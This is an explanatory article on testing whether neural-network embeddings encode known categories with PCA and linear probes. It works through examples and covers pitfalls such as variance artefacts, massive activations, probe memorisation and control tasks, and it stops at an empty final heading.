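# Testing with PCA and linear classifiers whether a model's embeddings encode known categories

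## What are embeddings, PCA and linear probes?

A trained neural network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers from which it computes its output. Principal component analysis (PCA) and linear probing are two ways to check whether embeddings contain information about a known category, such as a word's part of speech, the kind of object in a photograph, or whether a protein comes from a virus or a cell. PCA reduces a set of embeddings to a few dimensions so that researchers can plot them and see whether the categories form separate clusters. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the category from the embedding. When either test gives a good result, researchers often write that the model "encodes" the category, a word that covers several claims of very different strength.

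### Embeddings

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and passes the result to the next. An input therefore has a different embedding at every layer. An embedding of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so people talk about distances and directions between embeddings.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then produces one vector per token. The base size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers, so a sentence of 20 tokens yields a table of 20 by 768 numbers at each layer. These vectors depend on context, so "put" in the present tense and "put" in the past tense get different vectors. Older word embeddings, such as word2vec's, use the same vector for a word in every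 context.

Both tests need one vector per example. If the category belongs to a word, the researcher uses that word's vector, or averages the vectors of its tokens if it spans several. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026) also averages token vectors to get one vector for phrases such as "in the house". If the category belongs to a whole sequence, the researcher combines all its token vectors into one, which is called pooling, usually by taking their mean. For example, the Carpentries Incubator's programming lesson *Explainability methods* averages the 768-number token vectors in each film review to get a single 768-number vector. The alternative is to keep only the last token's vector, since in a model that reads from left to right, only that vector can depend on the entire input. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tests probes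 on both mean-pooled and last-token vectors. Image networks need pooling too. The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, outputs 2,048 numbers at each position of a 7 by 7 grid, about 100,000 in all, and pooling over the grid reduces these to 2,048.

Any result is specific to the chosen layer and pooling method. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about how a network represents something is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

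The model's weights stay fixed during both tests. If training the probe also adjusted the network, a high score would show that the network can learn the category, not that its embeddings already encoded it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. Fixed weights also save time, because the researcher can compute the embeddings once and store them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could train a probe on the stored embeddings of 6,000 images a second, read from disk.

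### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It uses no labels; the researcher colours the plotted points by category afterwards. For n embeddings x₁, …, xₙ of d numbers each, PCA works as follows.

1. Centre the data: compute the mean embedding μ and subtract it from every xᵢ.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ. This is a d by d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
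3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v of length 1 for which Cv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. The variance of the data along such a direction is exactly λ. Sort them from the largest λ to the smallest: these are the principal components.
4. Project: z = W(x − μ), where the rows of W are the first k eigenvectors. A plot uses k = 2.
5. Read off the share of variance that each component explains, which is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all d eigenvalues.

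Suppose a model represents three nouns and three verbs with the two-dimensional embeddings in the table. Each set runs from a rare word to a common one. The example is invented and small enough to work through by hand.

| Word | Category | Embedding | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sonnet | noun | (3, 1) | −4.2 | 1.4 |
| river | noun | (6, 4) | 0 | 1.4 |
| time | noun | (9, 7) | 4.2 | 1.4 |
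| abhor | verb | (1, 3) | −4.2 | −1.4 |
| carry | verb | (4, 6) | 0 | −1.4 |
| make | verb | (7, 9) | 4.2 | −1.4 |

The mean is (5, 5). After centring, each coordinate has variance 7 and the covariance between them is 5, so C has rows (7, 5) and (5, 7). Its eigenvalues are 12, along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, and 2, along (1, −1)/√2. Component 1 therefore explains 12/14 of the variance, or 86%, and component 2 explains the other 14%. Component 1 orders the words by how common they are, and the nouns and verbs have identical values on it, so all of the difference between noun and verb is on component 2.

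### The linear probe

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. For two categories it computes the probability that an example x belongs to the positive one as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where w holds one weight per dimension of the embedding and b is a constant. The probe answers "positive" when the score w·x + b is above zero, so the boundary between its two answers is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. For more than two categories, each category c gets its own weights and constant, and its probability is exp(w_c·x + b_c) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the categories. Flat boundaries limit what a linear classifier can do. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, proves that when the category with the highest linear score wins, each category occupies a single convex region. If category c beats every rival at two points, then, because all the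 scores are linear, it also beats them everywhere on the straight line between the two. High accuracy thus shows that most members of each category sit together in one such region.

Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct category) over a set of labelled examples. Researchers usually add a penalty, (α/2)‖w‖², that grows with the size of the weights. This is called regularisation. It matters because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and with as many dimensions as examples, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels, even random ones. The best strength for the penalty has to be found by experiment. Köhn used one, but Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, found that their probe did better without it.

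The probe's score must be measured on examples not used in training. The researcher fits the weights on a training set, chooses settings such as α on a validation set, and reports the score on a test set. How the data is split affects how hard the test is. Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries and cities from the vectors of their names. They split the data by place, so the probe was tested on countries that were not in the training set. Bei and colleagues labelled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others", and put a random 70% of the tokens in the training set. Occurrences of the same word can therefore fall on both sides of the split, which makes the task easier.

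Some probes described as linear are not. The Carpentries Incubator lesson calls its probe a simple linear classifier, but its code includes a hidden layer that sets negative numbers to zero. Such a probe can separate categories with a boundary that bends, so its success does not show that a linear probe would succeed.

Training logistic regression on the six words above with α at about 0.12 gives w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The score is the first coordinate minus the second, which is 2 for every noun and −2 for every verb. The predicted probability of being a noun is therefore 0.88 for each noun and 0.12 for each verb. (With no penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because once the probe separates the categories perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss a little more.) The weights point along component 2 because the labels differ in that direction, and the larger variance along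 component 1 doesn't affect this.

The probe can be tested on four new words: two nouns at (8, 5) and (4, 2), and two verbs at (6, 5) and (3, 5). The nouns score 3 and 2, and the verbs score 1 and −2. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%, because the verb with a score of 1 is above the cut-off of zero and is classified as a noun. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here it is 1, because both nouns score higher than both verbs. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The two measures differ because accuracy depends on the cut-off, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a cut-off of 1.5, the probe would have classified all four words correctly.

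Some studies train the probe on principal components instead of the full embedding. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* does this with the first 64 components, for numerical stability. A probe with weights a on those components is equivalent to a probe with weights Wᵀa on the original embedding, with zero weight on everything outside the 64 directions. The probe therefore cannot recover anything PCA discarded. In the six-word example, no classifier could tell the nouns from the verbs using component 1 alone.

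### The parts of a probing experiment

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard formal description. A model f, trained on a dataset Dₒ, maps an input x to an output ŷ. Its representation of x at layer l is fₗ(x). The probe g maps fₗ(x) to ẑ, a prediction of some property z of the input. The researcher trains and tests g on a probing dataset Dₚ of inputs labelled with their true values of z. The result is a performance score, Perf(g, f, Dₒ, Dₚ). In the *Pride and Prejudice* study, f is BERT, Dₒ is English Wikipedia plus about 11,000 unpublished books, l is the final layer, g is logistic regression, Dₚ is the 5,088 labelled tokens, and the score is an accuracy of 94%.

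A weak probe, an easy dataset or a different definition of z can change the score even when f stays the same. Writing the score with all four arguments is useful because people tend to read it as a fact about f alone. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the effect of changing z, using a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes classified the piece on a square as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

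Belinkov also asks how to interpret a probe's score, such as 87.8. A score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simpler predictor or representation. The simplest is the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common category. Bei and colleagues compared their 94% with the 47% that the same kind of probe reached on random vectors. But 70.1% of their tokens belong to "others", so always predicting that category would have scored about 70% without using the embeddings. The 94% is still well above that. Other comparisons test the probe itself, for instance by training it on random labels that it can only memorise.

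Researchers applied PCA and linear probes to neural networks well before the current models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the use of PCA back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. According to Belinkov, the first probing studies were perhaps those by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, both from 2015. Köhn wanted a better way to evaluate word embeddings, which people had mostly judged by word similarity and mostly in English. He trained linear classifiers on vectors from six embedding methods in seven languages, and predicted part of speech with 94.4% accuracy from one of them, word2vec's skip-gram method. Gupta and colleagues used 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors of 260 countries and 1,645 cities. On yes-or-no attributes such as membership of the World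 Bank, their accuracy was 90% for countries, against a majority baseline of 86%, and 99% for cities, against 97%. Their probe also ranked countries well by telephone calling code, apparently because calling codes follow geography, but it failed on the numeric ISO country codes, which are roughly alphabetical. In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks and called their classifiers "probes".

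### Four meanings of "the model encodes the category"

**The information is present.** In the weakest sense, a model encodes a category if its embeddings have any statistical dependence on that category. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines this as mutual information above some small threshold, where mutual information is the amount by which knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the category. The definition doesn't specify a method for reading the category out, and it is very easy to meet. Even the raw pixels of a photograph carry the information that it shows a lion, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense. A probe that beats chance on new examples shows that the information is there, but a failed probe doesn't show that it is missing, since the information may take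 a form that the probe cannot read.

A category is **linearly decodable** if a linear probe can predict it on held-out examples better than a stated baseline can. A linear probe tests this claim directly. Linear decodability depends on the form of the information and can change even when the amount does not. In a feed-forward network, a layer cannot add information about the input that the previous layer lacked (the data processing inequality). But when Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at different depths of ResNet-50 to sort images into 1,000 classes, the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The network had, if anything, lost information along the way, but it had rearranged the rest so that a flat boundary could separate the classes. Baker and colleagues draw a parallel with the eye, where the signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but the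 brain must process them further before a linear readout can find it. Some papers blur the distinction between the amount of information and its form. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026), for example, describes probe accuracy as a measure of how much information about the classes a representation holds, but probe accuracy measures only how well a linear classifier can extract that information.

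**The category dominates the variance.** Differences between the categories account for much of the spread of the embeddings, so the categories separate along the first few principal components. PCA tests this claim. If a plot shows separate clouds, that is also good evidence that the information is present, and if a straight line divides the clouds, that a linear probe would find it. A plot without separate clouds does not show that the information is missing. In the six-word example, the probe separated nouns from verbs perfectly on the training set, although the distinction accounted for only 14% of the variance. The *Pride and Prejudice* study found a comparable gap with a different unsupervised method. When Bei and colleagues used an algorithm to group the same embeddings without labels, the groups matched the narrative categories hardly better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index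 of 0.081 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In the strongest sense, **the model uses the category**, meaning that the information affects what the network computes next. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* treats this as a property of the whole model f, whereas presence and decodability are properties of the embedding. An embedding can hold a decodable category that no later layer uses. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat in a maze whose brain carries the texture of the walls in linearly decodable form, although the texture has no bearing on where the food is. Neither PCA nor a linear probe can show whether the model uses a category, because both examine only the embedding and not the output. To test for use, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or altering the information inside the network and checking whether the later computation changes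 as expected.

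## What can a PCA plot show, and how can it mislead?

PCA ignores the labels, so a category shows up in a PCA plot only if it, or something correlated with it, accounts for a large share of the variance. Even if categories overlap in the plot, the embeddings may still encode them. A reader can also mistakenly find meaning in a shape that PCA would produce from almost any data of the same kind.

### Variance and class separation

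Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and come from two equally large classes. On the first coordinate, the class means are −3 and 3, and each class has a variance of 1. The second coordinate is unrelated to the classes and has a variance of 100.

The variance of the first coordinate over all the examples is the variance within the classes plus the variance of the class means, 1 + 3² = 10. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix has 10 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first principal component is therefore the second coordinate, which has 100/110, or 91%, of the variance and the same distribution in both classes. A linear classifier can instead use only the sign of the first coordinate. If the values are normally distributed, it misclassifies only the examples that lie more than three standard deviations from their class mean toward the other class.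 These make up 0.13% of cases, so its accuracy is about 99.9%.

A plot of both components would still separate the classes along its second axis. But one more unrelated coordinate with a variance above 10 would move the class difference to the third component, which the plot doesn't show, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

For two equally sized classes a distance D apart, each with variance σ², the variance along the line between them is σ² + D²/4. The second term shrinks when one class is rarer than the other. PCA ranks directions by their total variance, while the classifier's accuracy in this example depends only on D/σ. The classes are 6 units apart, and would have to be about 20 units apart for their difference to become the first component. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 would also make their difference the first component, because it would raise that coordinate's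 variance to 1,000, but it would not change the classifier's accuracy.

### Unequal variance in trained networks

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether trained networks give very different amounts of variance to the features they compute. Using tasks where they knew the correct computation in advance, they trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs to output two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were statistically independent, and the network learned to output both perfectly on new examples.

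The researchers measured how strongly a layer represents a feature by using a regression to predict the layer's embeddings from the feature's value, then taking the share of variance explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. On the first two principal components, the embeddings formed two clean clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature made almost no visible difference. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components.

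The hard feature had little variance, but the network depended on it. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the typical embeddings with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answers about the hard feature without changing its answers about the easy one. Reversing the answers about the hard feature also took a smaller change than reversing those about the easy one.

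They found several causes for the gap. Networks learn simple features first, and features learned early end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy feature still explained more. Prevalence matters too: a feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the network reported both perfectly. (Part of that difference is arithmetic, for the reason given above about rare classes.)

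The remaining cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each with different intermediate results. For example, "exactly one of X and Y is true" can be built as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The variance spreads over these intermediate results instead of lying along a single direction for the final answer. The researchers allowed for this by regressing on every combination of the four inputs behind the hard feature. The gap then vanished, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

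Simple features don't always account for the most variance. In some image networks, an object's colour accounted for more variance than its shape, but the reverse was true in ResNets trained on the same images, although they also learned colour first. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features tended to account for more variance if the model had to output them earlier or if they had more possible values. These were all fairly small networks trained on synthetic data, so the 50% and 5% are not estimates for large pretrained models. But the results show that the variance a feature accounts for can be a poor guide to its importance, even when comparing features that the network has learned equally well.

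### Curves that come from PCA itself

PCA uses only the mean and the covariance matrix, so datasets with very different shapes can have identical components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this with a round-edged cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

Ordered inputs, such as years, integers or positions in a text, often form a characteristic curve in a PCA plot. Neighbouring inputs often have similar embeddings. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the result of applying PCA to a random walk, a sequence in which each vector is the previous one plus a random step. They wanted to interpret plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics holds for any such sequence.

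In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are almost orthogonal to each other. How similar two points on the walk are then depends only on their places in the sequence, and the principal components turn out to be waves. At step t of n, the position on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²).

That gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed the predicted curves closely.

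The walk follows half a cosine wave on component 1 and a full cosine wave on component 2. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one component against the other gives a parabola. Every step of the walk was in a random direction, but the plot shows a smooth arch and the two components capture three quarters of the variance, so a researcher might well mistake the arch for a discovery about the data.

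The same effect can make categories appear to separate. The function cos(πt/n) is positive in the first half of the walk and negative in the second. If someone coloured the first 500 steps red and the last 500 blue, the colours would split almost perfectly along component 1. Embeddings from a continuous recording or a long document could separate for the same reason if one category mostly comes before the other.

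PCA also generally produces wave patterns from spatial data in which nearby places are similar. In the late 1970s, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues began to map the principal components of human genetic variation across continents. They interpreted the gradients and waves on their maps as signs of particular migrations, but the patterns do not necessarily reflect those migrations.

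### Testing whether a shape is meaningful

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, had to rule out this kind of artefact. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds each nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned an embedding for each number. On the first three principal components, these embeddings lay along a helix in numerical order, and PCA can create waves from ordered inputs such as integers.

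The researchers first checked how much of the network's performance depended on the leading components. They kept the first k components at a given layer, set the others to zero, converted the result back to the original coordinates and ran the rest of the network on it. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. This is good evidence that those directions contain most of what the network needs. It is weaker evidence for the helix, because the leading components preserve as much of the variation as possible by design, whatever curve the data trace.

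They then compared the plots with what an artefact would look like. When PCA produces waves from data that contain none, each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more variance. The proton embeddings also showed a split between even and odd numbers. Smooth drift from one number to the next would not produce this, because the split puts immediate neighbours on opposite sides. The split also makes physical sense, because the standard formula for binding energy has a term for the pairing of protons and of neutrons. They made the comparison by eye, though, and not with a statistical test.

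The most direct evidence came from altering the helix. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the part of the plot that most resembled one, varied its parameters and looked at how the predictions changed. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, while widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. Unlike the other two checks, this one connects the shape itself to the network's output.

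### Scaling and very large values

In the worked example, multiplying one coordinate by 10 reordered the components. The coordinates of an embedding have no natural units, so the researcher has to decide how to scale them. Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, and only the correlations between coordinates affect the components. In the worked example, all directions would then have equal variance, so any of them could be the first component. Standardising also inflates coordinates that contain little except noise. Neither standardising nor leaving the coordinates as they are is right in general, so readers of a plot need to know which the researcher did.

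Scaling matters especially for language models, in which a few coordinates can have very large values at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in the middle layers of ten models. The first component's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A plot of such embeddings can consist of a few distant points and a dense blob containing everything else. Leaving out the first token reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

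With figures like these, "variance explained" is a poor measure of how much of the embedding a method has captured. Delisle and Tan also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds embeddings from a small set of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Keeping enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance in these embeddings would mean keeping only the first.

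Linear probes can work well even on layers where a few components explain most of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a very small number of components explained 95% of the variance, yet the probes' accuracy on English inflection stayed at about 90–100% through all the layers. Llama's embeddings did not show this concentration of variance. That is consistent with Delisle and Tan's result, because Llama's huge values are mainly at the first token, and Li and Subramani used only the vectors of the words they were testing.

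*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder problem. The largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% depending on the model. The largest five together accounted for about 19%. A principal component can combine many coordinates, so these figures are not directly comparable with the first component's share of the variance. Still, models differ enough that each is worth checking before plotting.

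*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) applies several remedies to measures of similarity between embeddings. One is to standardise the embeddings. Another is to subtract the mean and remove roughly the first d/100 components, where d is the number of dimensions (seven or eight components for 768 dimensions). A third is to replace each value with its rank, so that an enormous value counts only as the highest. Removing components is risky when looking for a category, because the category may be in them. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) tested removing components with classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human text. Removing the 25% of components with the highest variance harmed the results for all three models tested, whereas removing components with low or average variance did not.

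### Which components to plot or probe

A category that is not visible on components 1 and 2 may be clear on a later one. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) proposes correlating the property of interest with each component and plotting the embeddings along one that correlates strongly. This is a sensible way to find where the information is, but it uses the labels to choose the axes, so the plot can show a pattern that arose by chance. A set of 100 embeddings can have 99 components, and the best of them will typically have a correlation of 0.25 or more with randomly assigned labels. To guard against this, a researcher can choose the component using half of the examples and plot the other half. The plot should also give the component's number and its share of the variance. For example, a clean split on component 37, with 0.4% of the variance, is evidence that the category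 is decodable but does not dominate the variation in the embeddings.

Statisticians have rules for how many components to keep. A course chapter by SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, lists parallel analysis, the broken-stick rule and cross-validated reconstruction. Parallel analysis keeps the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random or shuffled data. Such rules help separate structure from noise, but they don't use the labels, so they can discard a low-variance component that separates the categories well.

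A probe trained only on the leading components loses such a component too. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, tested how much a classifier loses in practice. They took a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes and trained classifiers on the first d components of the output of each of its eight blocks, for many values of d.

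In the first four blocks, their linear classifier kept improving as they added components, up to the full set. The low-variance components therefore contained information about the classes that a probe on the first 100 would have missed. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy, probably because training had pulled the embeddings of each class close to the class mean, so that most of the remaining variation was between classes. The network had learned to output these ten classes, so there is no reason to expect the same concentration for a category that played no part in training.

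Even in the second half of the network, the components needed for that level of accuracy held only 20–40% of the variance. A researcher who followed the common rule of keeping 90% of the variance would have kept far more components than the classifier needed. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) reports a similar result for word embeddings. Performance levelled off well before the full number of dimensions, and the variance in a set of components was a poor guide to how well they did on language tasks. It is more informative to train the probe on the first 2, 10, 50 and 100 components and on the full embedding, and to report all the scores. If accuracy is high only on the full embedding, the category is decodable but lies mostly in directions with little variance.

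### t-SNE and UMAP

Many papers use t-SNE or UMAP for their plots instead of PCA. Both methods place points in two dimensions so that points close together in the full space stay close together. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then adjusts the plot until its own probabilities match. UMAP builds a weighted network of each point's nearest neighbours and arranges the plot to preserve it. UMAP is usually faster on large datasets and can add new points to an existing plot, which standard t-SNE cannot. Both can separate groups that overlap on the first two principal components. But their axes have no meaning, the sizes of clusters and the distances between them are unreliable, and the picture can change with the settings and the random starting point. Clusters with a gap between them may also not be separable by a flat boundary in the original space,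 so the gap is weaker evidence of linear decodability than a gap in a PCA plot. Like PCA, both methods favour directions with high variance, because these have the most influence on which points are neighbours. Lampinen and colleagues found that t-SNE showed their hard feature somewhat better than PCA when the network had learned one easy feature, but that with enough easy features the hard one became difficult to see in t-SNE plots too.

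### What a visible separation supports

A clear separation on the first two components is in one way better evidence than a high probe score, because PCA does not use the labels and so cannot overfit them. The probability that two groups of five examples split perfectly along component 1 by chance is 1 in 126. With 50 examples in each group, it is about 2 in 10²⁹. These figures assume independent examples and an axis chosen in advance, so they do not apply to ordered data such as the random walk, or to a component picked as the best of 99.

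If a straight line on a PCA plot divides the groups, and new examples also fall on the correct sides of it, the category is linearly decodable. This also means that the difference between the groups is one of the larger differences in that sample, at that layer and with that scaling.

However, the groups may differ in more than the category in the legend. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) plotted tweets from a dataset used to train and test models that classify text as positive or negative. One part of the dataset contains 1.6 million tweets that were labeled automatically from their emoticons, which were then deleted. The other contains 359 tweets about selected subjects, labeled by people. In five of the six language models tested, the two parts visibly separated on the first two components, although each contained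 both positive and negative tweets. If all the positive tweets had come from one part and all the negative ones from the other, the same plots would have looked like strong evidence that the models encode sentiment.

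## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of what it learns may have little to do with how the model represents the category. With enough weights, a probe can fit labels that follow no pattern, and it can memorise the labels of particular words.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with two categories. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many of them a linear classifier can fit. His count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on the same flat boundary in d dimensions. For a classifier with a constant term, like logistic regression, the fraction it can fit is

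2^−(n−1) · Σₖ (n−1 choose k), for k from 0 to d.

This is also the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With n = d + 1 points there are d tosses, so the probability is 1 and the classifier can fit every labelling. With n = 2(d + 1) there are 2d + 1 tosses, which give either at most d heads or at most d tails, but not both. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability is one half. In a plane, for example, a straight line can fit every labelling of three points and 32 of the 64 labellings of six.

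A linear probe on 768-dimensional embeddings can fit any labelling of 769 examples and half of all labellings of 1,538. The share it can fit falls abruptly, from 99.99% at 1,400 examples to about 0.004% at 1,700. Perfect accuracy on a training set of 1,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the embeddings encode the categories. The halfway point rises with dimension, to 8,194 examples for 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so a probe on a wider model can fit arbitrary labels on more examples. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) advise comparing embeddings of the same size where possible.

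Testing on held-out examples solves this problem if those examples are really new. A probe can fit 1,000 random training labels perfectly, but it scores at chance on test examples whose labels are also random, because nothing in the training set helps to predict those labels.

The protection fails when test items repeat training items. In part-of-speech tagging, the word "make" may occur hundreds of times in the training text and dozens of times in the test text, nearly always as a verb. A probe that can recognise the word from its embedding only has to remember that "make" is a verb. Its test score will be high even if the embedding contains no general information about verbs. The random split in the *Pride and Prejudice* study allowed this. Keeping all occurrences of a word on the same side of the split would prevent it.

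### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two context-dependent layers on top of a layer of fixed word vectors.

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Make" might become an adjective and "river" a preposition.
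3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context, in both the training and the test text.
4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the same embeddings, but with the random tags.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. A probe that memorised them perfectly would be right on every test word that also occurred in training, and its best guess for any other word would be the most common tag. If 3% of the test words were new and 13% of those had the most common tag, its accuracy would be 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%.

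Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on ELMo's first context-dependent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All the probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags. The large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the embeddings organise words by part of speech. Making the probes much smaller considerably lowered their accuracy on the random tags but barely changed it on the real ones. Such probes are usually restrained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but this did not reliably help.

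The linear probe reached 71.2% because each word had only one random tag, and the vectors for different occurrences of a word have enough in common for a linear classifier to recognise many words. A large training set does not prevent this kind of memorising. The accuracy is surprising given Cover's result, which implies that a linear probe on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors could have learned very little from the roughly 950,000 words of training text if every occurrence had its own random tag.

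The 71.2% estimates how accurate the probe could be by memorising alone. The probe trained on real tags may have learned something quite different, so the figure doesn't mean that memorising produced 71.2 points of the real score. Selectivity is therefore useful as a warning about the probe, but it shouldn't be read as a corrected accuracy.

Low selectivity doesn't always count against a nonlinear probe. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. The simplest probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0% right. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% right, although it did slightly better on the control task (93.0%). Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe can't extract some of the information about syntax.

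### Comparing layers

Researchers often compare probe accuracy across layers to find where a model represents a category, but comparing selectivity instead can reverse the ranking. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first context-dependent layer and 96.6% on the second. Control accuracy fell more, from 71.2% to 65.2%, so selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4.

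Their explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the fixed word vectors. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so a probe on the first layer may be using it instead of a more general representation of nouns and verbs. This is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it, because selectivity also rises if a layer loses information about word identity without representing part of speech any better.

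Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised a related objection to control tasks in general in *Probing via Prompting*. If the probe alone learned the random labels, control accuracy would not depend on the embeddings. They tested this by resetting the weights of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to random values. Control accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a nonlinear one, which shows that it depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. It fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for their own method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 output the label. That drop is harder to interpret because GPT-2 does the classifying, so resetting its weights also damages the classifier.

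Each word determines its random label, so any embedding that identifies the word also contains information about the label. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same embeddings. When someone uses it to compare layers or models, a difference may come from how well each preserves word identity.

### Control tasks and permuted labels

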